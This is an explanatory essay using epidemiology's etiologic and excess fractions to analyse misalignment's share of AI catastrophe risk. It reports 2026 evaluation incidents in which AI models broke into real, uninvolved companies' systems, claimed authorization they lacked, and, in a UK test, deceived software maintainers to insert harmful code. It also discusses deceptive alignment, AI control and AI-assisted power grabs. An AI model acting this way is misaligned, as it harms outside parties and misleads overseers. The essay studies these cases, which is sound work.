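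The models' behavior also contributed, since the models carried out the attacks. It is harder to establish whether their *misbehavior* was necessary, because that depends on what a better-behaved model would have done with the same instructions and open connection. Anthropic tested this by restarting the transcripts just before harmful steps and letting different models choose the next step. Mythos 5 declined to continue in only about 23 percent of replays from the point where it had committed to its plan. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined every time from that point.

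In another incident, replacing the model with Opus 5 would have made little difference. An unreleased research model had started to attack systems near its original target, and Opus 5 almost always continued the attack when it took over at that point. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 declined in about three-quarters of replays. A comparison with what would have happened "without the misbehavior" therefore has to specify what replaces it, just as "without smoking" does. The replays covered only one step, so they don't show whether a model that declined would have returned to the attack later.

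The open connection and the model's behavior were probably both necessary for the Mythos 5 breach. If so, each accounts for the whole breach, and their shares add up to 200 percent. Another component was that Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. Its tests indicate that these filters would have stopped all three of the original incidents.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a second misconfiguration stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into a third party's system. A working exit would probably have prevented that breach. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that allowed it to quit without penalty, the model abandoned the task every time within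 four turns of discovering that its target had shut down.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations "rather than four independent model failures". This is a reasonable view of where the easiest fix lay, because the same outside partner had built all four tests. But "rather than" implies that blaming the partner reduces the models' share of the blame, which isn't true where the breach needed both.

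### Did the behavior count as misalignment?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It argued that the models had false information about their situation and did what the exercise asked. By September it had concluded instead that their behavior reflected two forms of misalignment: reasoning biased toward whatever justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

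If a model attacks a real company through an honest and reasonable mistake, the false instructions explain most of what went wrong. Several of Anthropic's experiments count against the view that Mythos 5 made such a mistake. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly labeled about 1 percent of the pieces that way.

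The researchers also added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. Correcting much of the mistaken belief didn't change the conduct, so the belief can't be the whole explanation. When told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, the model did stop taking its original route, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

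In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered that company. When researchers inserted follow-up questions into the transcript, it claimed to have authorization 75 percent of the time. When they asked who had granted the authorization, it always conceded that it had none. A notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it engaged with the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

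Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond completing its exercise. If misalignment requires an ultimate goal that nobody intended, its etiologic fraction among these incidents is zero. If it also includes unintended intermediate aims that a system adopts while pursuing an assigned goal, misalignment contributed to most or all of them. The wider reading fits the definition used so far, since neither the developer nor the test's designers intended the models to break into an uninvolved company. The case for counting misalignment as a contributor is strongest for Mythos 5 and weakest for the early Opus 4.6, which kept trying to stop. But the breaches involved overzealous pursuit of an assigned task, so they are much weaker evidence about systems with plans of their own.

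### What repeated runs add to a record

The research model eventually noticed that it was attacking a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Its researchers later restarted the model from the moment it recognized the company was real and let it take up to ten further actions. It backed off in 5.5 percent of these replays, so the original record was accurate but described a rare outcome.

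Even the 5.5 percent figure does not settle the risk over longer runs. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped in 43 percent of runs after 100 actions and in 94 percent after 500. If instead some runs would stop at once and the rest never would, the figure would stay at 5.5 percent however long the runs lasted. Anthropic raised both possibilities and did not know which was closer to the truth.

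A transcript can show that a factor played a part in an outcome, but not how often the same situation would end the same way. Researchers need repeated runs under fixed conditions to estimate that frequency, and a second set of runs without the factor to estimate an excess fraction.

Anthropic's simulated exercises provide something close to this. Each exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and the researchers recorded how often each model took at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Sonnet 5 in 12 percent. If we treat the use of Mythos 5 as the factor, replacing it with Opus 5 would have reduced harmful runs by 62 percent, since (82 − 31)/82 = 0.62. Replacing it with Sonnet 5 would have reduced them by 85 percent.

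Neither figure is an excess fraction for misalignment, because the replacements misbehaved too. A replacement that never took a severely harmful action would bring the reduction to 100 percent. The rates also come from an artificial setting in which an automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behavior, and models that concluded their surroundings were fake were correct. Anthropic doesn't know how often comparable situations arise in ordinary use.

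### The UK tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar incident in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises by AI agents, which are models that work through many steps without supervision. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. The most serious was a sustained attempt to insert harmful code into a public software project, in which the agent used deception to win the maintainers' approval. One maintainer refused the code, so one component of a sufficient cause was missing, and AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world.

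This time AISI had given the agents internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. So although an accidental connection was necessary for the particular breaches in Anthropic's tests, it isn't necessary for this kind of conduct. The misconfiguration has a smaller excess fraction if we count any unsanctioned attack by an AI model in 2026 as a case than if we count only breaches of the organizations in Anthropic's disclosure.

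In the 122 runs, AISI compared a new simulated network with an existing one and tried seven models on them. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If each run used one model, the rates are as follows.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
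| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI reports no runs with the internet connection closed or with the developers' filters switched on. This hardly matters for the connection, because an agent can't act on the live internet without access to it, so the excess fraction for access is 100 percent by definition. The effect of the filters is an empirical question, and it can't be estimated from these runs without a comparison where the filters were on.

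Some runs had faulty instructions, which led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage unsanctioned actions, but it also saw agents take such actions when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions can't have been necessary in every case. We would need the rates of unsanctioned action with faulty and with correct instructions to say how many cases the faulty instructions account for, and the incident report doesn't give those rates.

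The difference between the models, 21 percent against 3, is also less certain than 78 separate runs would normally make it. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. That agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used, so misconduct in one run made misconduct in the next more likely. Nine runs that influence each other provide less evidence than nine independent ones, and repeating the whole exercise could give quite different results.

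### A catastrophe that has not happened

We have no transcript of a future catastrophe and cannot repeat the run. We can only specify how it might happen and work out what follows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe at a constant rate of 2 percent a year, and that all other causes together would do so at 1 percent a year. Suppose also that the two are independent, and that eliminating misalignment would leave the other 1 percent unchanged.

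The combined rate is 3 percent a year. Treating these as continuous rates, the probability of a catastrophe within T years is 1 − e^(−0.03T) with misalignment and 1 − e^(−0.01T) without it. At every moment, misalignment is twice as likely as everything else to cause the first catastrophe, so it causes two-thirds of first catastrophes whatever the horizon. The excess fraction is

1 − (1 − e^(−0.01T)) / (1 − e^(−0.03T)),

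which falls as T grows.

| Horizon | Risk with misalignment | Risk without it | Etiologic fraction | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 26% | 10% | 67% | 63% |
| 50 years | 78% | 39% | 67% | 49% |
| 100 years | 95% | 63% | 67% | 33% |
| 200 years | 99.8% | 86% | 67% | 13% |

Within ten years, a second route would lead to catastrophe in few futures, so nearly all the catastrophes that misalignment causes are excess cases. Over a century, half of them would have happened anyway through another route. If one person claims that solving misalignment would remove "most of the risk" and another claims it would remove "a third of it", they may agree about the dangers but have different time horizons in mind.

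The fall in the absolute risk follows another pattern. Removing misalignment lowers the probability of catastrophe by 16 percentage points at ten years, by a maximum of about 38 points at 55 years, and by 32 points at 100. At very distant horizons it makes almost no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. It does make a difference to when, because the expected wait rises from 33 years to 100. (This is the time lost that the previous section offered as an alternative to both fractions.)

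The etiologic fraction stays at 67 percent only if the ratio between the two rates stays the same. Suppose somebody finds a reliable way to align AI systems after 20 years, which ends the danger from misalignment, while the other routes continue at 1 percent a year. At 20 years the etiologic fraction is still 67 percent. By 100 years it has dropped to 40 percent, because all the later catastrophes come from other routes. The excess fraction at 100 years is 16 percent.

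### Why first events cannot test independence

Each future in this model has two dates, one on which misalignment would cause a catastrophe and one on which something else would. We can observe only the earlier date. Statisticians call this a problem of *competing risks*, and it arises in medicine because if a patient dies of a heart attack, doctors can't observe when cancer would have killed them.

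Suppose we could record the date and cause of the first catastrophe in a vast number of worlds like ours. Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that such records can't reveal whether the date when misalignment would cause a catastrophe is independent of the date when the other cause would. Whatever the dependence between the two dates, some model with independent dates would produce the same records. We could still calculate the etiologic fraction, because we would see that misalignment came first in two-thirds of the catastrophes. But the excess fraction would remain uncertain, because it depends on what would have happened later in those worlds if misalignment hadn't caused a catastrophe.

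In all three rows of the next table, first catastrophes occur at 2 percent a year from misalignment and 1 percent a year from other routes.

| What would have happened where misalignment struck first | Excess fraction at 10 years | Excess fraction at 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| No other catastrophe, ever | 67% | 67% |
| Another catastrophe at an independent rate of 1% a year | 63% | 33% |
| Another catastrophe exactly one year later | 6% | 0.1% |

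A record of first events determines the etiologic fraction, but the excess fraction could still be anything from zero up to that value. This is the reverse of the veterans' problem, where the excess fraction was known and the etiologic fraction wasn't.

The assumption that the routes are independent can fail badly in ordinary ways. Suppose half the worlds are careful and run no risk of catastrophe, while the other half are careless, with rates of 4 percent a year from misalignment and 2 percent from other routes. Over 100 years, about half of all the worlds suffer a catastrophe, and misalignment comes first in two-thirds of those. An observer who didn't know about the two kinds of world would see the overall rate of catastrophe fall as the careless worlds dropped out. If she assumed that the routes were independent and their rates declined over time, her model would fit the records perfectly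 and give an excess fraction of 59 percent. The true excess fraction is 13 percent, because the worlds where misalignment caused the catastrophe were all careless, and most of them would otherwise have had one by another route within the 100 years.

We have only one world, so we can't collect even these inadequate records. Any case for or against independence has to come from knowledge of the routes themselves, especially the components they share. The 2026 incidents provide a little of that knowledge. Anthropic's filters are a safeguard against misuse, meant to stop people from using its models to attack others. According to Anthropic's tests, the same filters would have blocked the three original breaches, in which nobody was attempting misuse. A developer that ran capable models without them would be exposed to both misuse and misalignment, and to that extent the calculation that assumes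 independence overstates how much of the risk would go away if misalignment were eliminated.

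## Reading statements about misalignment's share of AI risk

Nobody can collect records from many worlds, so any figure for misalignment's share of AI risk is somebody's judgment. Before assessing that judgment, a reader has to work out whether it refers to the etiologic fraction or the excess fraction. This is hard to tell because "due to", "from" and "because of" fit both equally well.

Take another invented set of 100 equally likely futures, each with an AI catastrophe before 2100.

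| What misalignment did | Futures | Etiologic case? | Excess case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped to cause the catastrophe, and no other route would have led to one by 2100 | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Helped to cause the catastrophe, but another route would have led to one by 2100 | 40 | Yes | No |
| Took no part | 25 | No | No |

Misalignment's etiologic fraction is 75 percent and its excess fraction is 35 percent. Several statements people might make about these futures are true, but very similar-sounding ones are false.

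| Sentence | True? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI plays a part in most AI catastrophes. | Yes | It helps to cause 75 |
| Most AI catastrophes would happen even if every system were aligned. | Yes | 65 would remain |
| Solving misalignment would remove about a third of the risk. | Yes | It would avert 35 |
| Solving misalignment would remove most of the risk. | No | It would avert only 35 |
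| About two-thirds of the risk has nothing to do with misalignment. | No | Only 25 have nothing to do with it |
| Most of the risk is due to misalignment. | Depends on the meaning of "due to" | 75 or 35 |
| Misalignment is a bigger danger than misuse. | Unknown | The futures are not sorted by misuse |

The first two sentences are both true, although they could come from opposite sides of a debate. The fifth repeats the mistake that Levine found in discussions of breast cancer, where researchers assumed that all cases outside the excess fraction were unrelated to the known causes. As for the last, misuse might have contributed to any number of the 100 catastrophes, including some that also needed misalignment.

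A share of the risk also differs from a probability. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 20 percent, then misalignment helps to cause a catastrophe in 15 percent of all futures (75 percent of 20). Removing it would lower the risk by 7 percentage points (35 percent of 20), to 13 percent. Four people could therefore put "the risk from misalignment" at 75, 35, 15 and 7 percent while agreeing about everything that might happen.

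### Two estimates from 2022

That ambiguity came up in a discussion under a post on LessWrong, an online forum. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022) argued that training tends to favor AI systems that behave well only because doing so serves some other goal. When a reader asked for numbers, Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher who posts as evhub, gave about 60 percent for an existential catastrophe "due to deceptive alignment specifically". An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

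Another reader, Ivan Vendrov, asked whether the 60 percent was the probability of such a catastrophe or deceptive alignment's share of AI catastrophes, with the other 40 percent going to misuse and other problems. Hubinger replied that it was the probability, and that he put the total risk from AI at about 80 percent. Deceptive alignment's share was therefore 60/80, or 75 percent. If the 60 percent had been the share, the probability would have been 48 percent. By assigning the other 40 percent to other causes, Vendrov also assumed that the shares of different causes add up to 100 percent.

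Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave lower figures in the same discussion. He put the total risk of misalignment this century at "maybe 20%" and wrote that there were significant other risks from AI "on top of that", for a total of perhaps 40 percent. These estimates are old, and Christiano added that his figure for misalignment had ranged from 5 to 25 percent at different times, but they are detailed enough to work through here.

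The phrase "on top of that" suggests that he assigned each catastrophe either to misalignment or to something else, not both. The natural interpretation is that he was counting first causes. Out of 100 possible futures, misalignment causes the first catastrophe in 20, something else about AI causes it in another 20, and 60 have no AI catastrophe this century. Misalignment then accounts for half the risk, an etiologic fraction of 50 percent.

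The excess fraction depends on what would happen without misalignment in the 20 futures where it causes a catastrophe. Of the other 80 futures, 20 have an AI catastrophe of another kind, a risk of 25 percent. If the first 20 futures would face the same risk without misalignment, 5 of them would have a catastrophe anyway. Removing misalignment would then lower the total risk from 40 percent to 25 percent, so the excess fraction would be 15/40, or 37.5 percent.

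Other assumptions about the rescued futures give other results.

| Risk of another AI catastrophe in the rescued futures | Total risk without misalignment | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 13% | 22.5% | 44% |
| 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 0% |

The second row assumes that the two dangers are independent and have constant rates throughout the century. A future rescued from misalignment in 2070 has only 30 years left for something else to go wrong, so its risk is lower than 25 percent. The later rows would be more plausible if the worlds that handle alignment badly also handle everything else badly. Nothing in Christiano's comment favors one row over another, so his figures support "half the risk" as an etiologic fraction but not as an excess fraction.

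The same calculation has a surprising result for Hubinger's figures. Deceptive alignment comes first in 60 futures, and another AI catastrophe does in 20 of the remaining 40, a risk of 50 percent. If the 60 rescued futures face that risk too, 30 of them have a catastrophe anyway. The total risk falls from 80 percent to 50, and the excess fraction is 30/80, which is again 37.5 percent. Hubinger attributed three-quarters of the risk to his factor and Christiano attributed half to his, but on the same assumption both would expect its removal to avert the same proportion of catastrophes. Hubinger's other dangers are worse, so more of the rescued futures succumb to them. (In percentage points he would still expect twice the benefit, 30 instead of 15.)

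The two factors are not quite the same, however. Deceptive alignment is only one kind of misalignment, and some of Hubinger's other 20 catastrophes might involve another kind. Hubinger also gave no time frame, whereas Christiano specified this century.

Christiano also put the risk from misalignment before AI systems are "in the driver's seat" at 10 to 20 percent, and he thought this was often the more relevant risk to ask about. That range can't be divided by his total of 40 percent to get misalignment's share, because the total covers the whole century and the range stops earlier. He also thought extinction made up only about half of the total risk. If a case means human extinction, there are about 20 cases in 100 futures, and we can't tell from his figures whether misalignment caused all of them or none.

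### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Recent publications seldom put a number on misalignment's share, but they often describe causes in words that suggest one fraction or the other.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, included an open question about the biggest misconception concerning catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent named the idea that the risk "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society", such as growing inequality or autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. "Stems from" refers to how catastrophes come about, and so does the etiologic fraction. But "and not" presents the two causes as alternatives, when a catastrophe could need both. For example, rival armies might rush to adopt autonomous weapons, one of which might then start a war that nobody intended. So even if structural harms contribute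 to most catastrophes, misalignment's etiologic fraction need not be any smaller.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) also uses etiologic wording. The researchers asked language models for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", wording taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The factor is AI as a whole, and the question has no end date. If AI killed everyone in 2090 and a nuclear war would otherwise have done so in 2095, AI would still have caused the extinction. The 10 percent in the title therefore isn't an estimate of how much safer humanity would be without AI.

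The same prompt defines four causes and states that they can interact. It lists the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, and the theft of AI systems by malicious actors under organizational risks. A catastrophe in which a thief steals a system and releases it as an uncontrolled agent belongs under both. Anyone dividing the 10 percent among the four causes would first have to decide how to count such cases.

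Wording that compares the world with and without a factor points to the excess fraction. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* argues that "even if we solve alignment" humanity could still face catastrophe from the ways people choose to use AI. This claim is about the 65 futures in which removing misalignment would not help. It would be true even if there were only one such future, so it does not indicate how many there are. An expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise expects the potential for catastrophic misuse to remain "even with safety measures in place".

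*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to a usable figure. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over the next five years, and defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a civilizational scale. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent for each of 18 risks. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10 percent, and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

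An excess fraction needs a time horizon, a definition of a case and a comparison between two scenarios, and these results have all three. But the comparison concerns mitigations in general, not the removal of misalignment, and the thresholds don't show how much the risk falls. A risk could cross the 10 percent line by dropping from 11 percent to 9, a fall of 18 percent, or from 30 percent to 6, a fall of 80 percent.

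Readers can't add the 24 figures to get a total either. If each risk were exactly 5 percent, they would add up to 120 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 percent if the risks were independent, and 5 percent if the same catastrophe involved all of them. Without a total, a reader can't work out any single risk's share.

One common way of sorting risks gives neither the etiologic nor the excess fraction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts them by who or what is primarily responsible: people who misuse AI, misaligned systems, or interactions within a larger system. Each catastrophe gets a single label, so the shares must add up to 100 percent. In the 100 futures, misalignment might be the primary cause in all 75 of its catastrophes, or in far fewer if somebody judged careless developers more to blame. We could not work out from either answer how many catastrophes an aligned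 system would have averted. Yet the classification's stated purpose is to understand where to intervene, and the excess fraction is the relevant one for that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recognizes that misuse can enable misalignment, but a single label hides those cases.

### What counts as misalignment

Neither fraction has a value until someone defines what the factor includes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several ways of classifying the dangers and finds them "fairly subjective". One scheme distinguishes malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AI. Another distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The boundaries between categories also vary. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* counts reckless deployment as misuse, so a company's decision to rush an untested system into service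 might count as misuse even if the harm occurred because the system pursued the wrong aims.

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can do.) He argued that people use AI as a tool at present, but once AI systems can act as agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to go off and do something harmful by itself. In his view, the events will then look much the same as if the system had decided to do the harm without being told, differing only in "the very first bit".

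He added that many of the technical defenses overlap. Developers can use much of the same equipment to watch for bad behavior by users and by AI systems. A system secretly waiting to turn against its developers poses a similar problem to one in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger, since in both cases a rare input sets off a radical change in behavior. A message from one AI system that made another do something bad would resemble a jailbreak, in which a person finds an input that gets around a system's rules.

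Ngo thought that who is involved often matters more to governments than whether a danger counts as misuse. If terrorists are the likely makers of AI-designed bioweapons, that is a reason not to release powerful systems openly. But if states are the likely makers, open release might help, because states will have the systems anyway and everyone else could use open ones for defense. Similarly, a misaligned system on one private server is a different problem from one deployed throughout a major military. Ngo suggested a single category, the *misaligned coalition*, meaning a group of humans and AI systems that tries to take power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

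Adopting that category would change both fractions. Suppose that a misaligned system was trying to seize power in all 75 futures where misalignment contributed, and that in 30 of the 40 redundant futures, the only other route to catastrophe was a power grab by people using AI. Suppose also that 15 of the 25 catastrophes without misalignment were such power grabs, and that no other route would have led to catastrophe in those 15 futures.

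| Factor | Etiologic fraction | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 75% | 35% |
| Misaligned coalitions | 90% | 80% |

The etiologic fraction rises because 15 more catastrophes now involve the factor. The excess fraction more than doubles because removing every misaligned coalition would prevent those 15 catastrophes and also block both routes in the 30 futures. The futures are the same in both rows, so two people who quoted 35 and 80 percent could mistake a difference in how they defined the category for a disagreement about the dangers of AI.

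It is still useful to distinguish misuse from misalignment, because the excess fraction for misalignment depends on the "very first bit". An agent that faithfully pursues its user's aims will try to seize power if a dictator tells it to, but not if nobody does. Making AI systems aligned in this sense therefore averts takeovers that nobody ordered, but not those ordered by a dictator, however similar the two look once they are under way.

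Some remedies also help with only one of the problems. *Risk Areas*, an unofficial summary of a report on AGI safety, lists tighter security and access restrictions as measures against misuse, and better supervision of the system as a measure against misalignment. Restricting who can use a system does little if the system is dangerous in anybody's hands. A remedy for one problem can even worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. If a technique prevented ten catastrophes from misalignment and enabled ten from misuse, a count of misaligned coalitions would show no change, while separate counts for misalignment and misuse would show both effects.

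Ngo's argument is strongest for measures that act on something the two routes share. If better monitoring would stop an agent from seizing power regardless of who gave the order, an estimate of its value should treat its absence as the factor and count the catastrophes it would avert, including those from misuse. Someone deciding whether to fund alignment research needs the fraction for misalignment. Both figures can be calculated from the same futures, but they are not interchangeable.

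### Asking experts for a share

Lung cancer researchers have far better data than anyone has on AI catastrophes, but they too have run into trouble by asking experts for a cause's share without defining what "share" means. In *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks*, Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004) wanted to put an upper limit on the share of US lung cancer deaths due to poorly studied pollutants. They planned to estimate the shares due to well-studied causes and work out how much was left.

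A preprint version, *A Strategy for Bounding Attributable Risk*, takes ranges from published research: 70 to 95 percent of the deaths for smoking, 2 to 21 percent for radon gas in homes and 1 to 5 percent for asbestos. From these it calculates that all the other pollutants together accounted for at most 3.2 percent. It proposes that researchers re-examine any future estimate above about 3 percent. An existing estimate for diesel exhaust, 1,787 cancers a year, passed because it was below the paper's limit of 4,716.

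Ha-Duong and colleagues defined a cause's share as the proportion of cases that eliminating the exposure would avoid, which is the excess fraction. But their upper limit for smoking included every lung cancer death among people exposed to smoke, apart from a small allowance for cancers that arise spontaneously. Some of those people might have died of lung cancer anyway because of radon or asbestos, so the upper limit allowed for redundant cases, which the definition excluded.

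Smoking and a pollutant can both help cause the same deaths, so a large share for smoking doesn't by itself limit the pollutant's etiologic fraction. The calculation allowed for some of these joint cases, but how many depended on further assumptions.

Greenland, who had helped define the two fractions in 1988, wrote a severe reply, *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology* (2004). His main complaint was that nobody had explained what the limits meant. He asked whether the people who proposed 70 percent as a lower limit for smoking were completely certain that the true figure was higher and, if so, why they had not chosen 67 or 75 percent. He suspected that they chose 70 because people like round numbers, and he called this the result of "demanding a sharp answer to an ill-defined question". In a society that counted in twelves, he suggested, they would have picked eight-twelfths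 or nine-twelfths.

Greenland also doubted that consulting experts would help. In his experience, epidemiologists often had a distorted view of the research in their own specialty and took a lack of statistical significance to mean no effect. He preferred a careful statistical analysis of the published studies, with experts reviewing the work.

In *Response to Sander Greenland's Critique of Bounding Analysis*, Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan (2004) answered that they wanted only a rough limit for causes with too little evidence for ordinary methods. They had begun to interview experts. They defined a limit as the highest or lowest share of lung cancer deaths that an expert believed a factor could cause, "singly and in combination with other exposures". They asked the experts for the highest possible share of deaths "due to this factor".

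The rough limits are defensible, since an order-of-magnitude answer can be useful without a precise level of confidence. But the reply made the ambiguity worse. The original definition covered deaths that people could avoid, while the new one covered deaths that a factor causes alone or with others, which sounds like the etiologic fraction. An expert who heard "due to this factor" could estimate either quantity. At the end of each interview, Casman and colleagues asked the expert to check that he or she was equally confident in all the limits. That wouldn't reveal the problem, because an expert can be equally confident about two different quantities.

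The ambiguity makes little difference for smoking. People who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes have 10 to 15 times the usual risk of dying of lung cancer, so the excess fraction among them is at least 90 percent, and the etiologic fraction must be between 90 and 100 percent. The ambiguity could matter a great deal for radon, for which the highest relative risk that Ha-Duong and colleagues calculated was 1.53. That gives an excess fraction of 35 percent among exposed people, so the etiologic fraction could be anywhere from 35 to 100 percent.

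Misalignment in the 100 futures resembles radon more than smoking, because its relative risk is 1.54 (100 catastrophes with it and 65 without). When experts disagree about the share of AI risk due to misalignment, much of the disagreement could therefore come from interpreting the question differently.

Greenland's remedy isn't available for AI, because there are no studies of past AI catastrophes to analyze. This strengthens the argument from Casman and colleagues that expert judgment is useful when decisions can't wait for better evidence. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, later argued more generally for using expert judgment to supplement other kinds of evidence. But experts' answers about AI can't be checked against a known number of deaths, as answers about lung cancer could, so it is even more important that everyone answer the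 same question.

### How to word a claim

A survey could obtain both fractions by asking three questions instead of one:

1. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100?
2. If one happens by then, what is the probability that misaligned AI helped to cause it?
3. What would the probability in question 1 be if every advanced AI system were aligned from now on and nothing else changed?

The second answer is the etiologic fraction. If misalignment never prevents a catastrophe, the proportional fall from the first answer to the third is the excess fraction. The answers can also be checked for consistency, because removing misalignment can't avert more catastrophes than misalignment helps to cause. Answers of 40, 50 and 25 percent are consistent, since the fall is 37.5 percent, but answers of 40, 50 and 10 percent are not, since removing misalignment would then avert 75 percent of catastrophes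 when misalignment contributes to only half of them.

Anyone making a claim about misalignment's share of AI risk should define misalignment and what would replace it, give a time horizon, and state what counts as a catastrophe. They should also specify whether the number refers to catastrophes that misalignment helps to cause or to those that would not happen without it. If the number is an excess fraction, they should state what else they assume would go wrong in the futures where misalignment is prevented.

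Christiano's figures don't include all of this, but a version of his claim with the gaps filled in might read: "Misaligned AI helps to cause half of the AI catastrophes by 2100, counting both extinction and permanent loss of control. If every advanced system were aligned, the total risk would fall from 40 percent to 25 percent, assuming that the futures saved would face the same 25 percent risk of another AI catastrophe as the rest."

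## What risk would remain if misalignment were removed

Removing misalignment could mean correcting the aims of AI systems, not using the systems, or stopping them from doing harm. Each would leave a different level of risk, so each gives a different excess fraction.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they ask how much longer people would live without lung cancer. In *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, Greenland (2005) considers a heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. If someone had persuaded him never to start smoking, he might have lived much longer, because his risk of heart disease would also have been lower. If a new chemotherapy had cured the cancer instead, he might soon have died of a heart attack caused by his smoking. Like Levine, Greenland concludes that figures meant to guide policy should refer to a specific action that someone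 could take.

### Correcting, withholding or blocking

In the 100 catastrophic futures from the previous section, misalignment helped cause 75 catastrophes, 40 of which would have happened anyway by another route. As before, suppose that in 30 of those 40 the only other route was a power grab by people using AI, and that 15 of the 25 catastrophes without misalignment were also power grabs. Suppose also that every power grab relies on the same advanced systems.

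Giving these systems the aims their developers intended would avert 35 catastrophes. The systems would be as capable as before, and people could still use them to seize power.

If nobody deployed any system that might be misaligned, the power grabs would fail as well. That would avert 35 + 30 + 15 = 80 catastrophes. But misalignment helped cause only 75, so the 80 percent is the excess fraction for deploying advanced AI, not for misalignment. The policy has a wider effect because developers, unsure which systems are misaligned, would have to withhold aligned ones too.

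Developers could also leave the systems' aims uncorrected and use monitoring and restrictions to prevent harm, which is known as *AI control*. Levine points out that the usual formula for an attributable fraction assumes only that the extra risk disappears, which can happen without eliminating the exposure. But the underlying danger remains in a misaligned system under control, as it does in the smoker after chemotherapy. If the safeguards fail in one in five of the futures where misalignment would have caused a catastrophe, they avert 28 of the 35 catastrophes that needed misalignment.

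People plotting a power grab may also be unable to rely on misaligned systems. The safeguards hold in 24 of the 30 futures where a power grab was the other route to catastrophe. If the plotters can't get the systems to carry out their plans in half of those 24, another 12 catastrophes are averted.

| What replaces the misaligned systems | Catastrophes averted | Catastrophes remaining | Excess fraction |
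|---|---|---|---|
| The same systems with intended aims | 35 | 65 | 35% |
| No deployment of systems that might be misaligned | 80 | 20 | 80% (for deployment) |
| Misaligned systems under control, still usable by plotters | 28 | 72 | 28% |
| Misaligned systems under control, often useless to plotters | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Blocking the harm could therefore leave more risk than correcting the aims, or less.

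People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about what risk would remain without misalignment. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who regarded AI systems as tools with no will of their own and thought any danger to civilization comes from the people using them. If they are right, correcting the systems' aims would avert almost none of the danger, though withholding the systems could avert much of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate concerns, according to Gizmodo. Giving AI systems the intended aims would directly address only the autonomy risks.

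Some of the remaining catastrophes might not involve deliberate misuse either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud argued that even if developers could align AI systems to particular people or groups, civilization might still head toward outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake.

### The argument that aligned AI is dangerous

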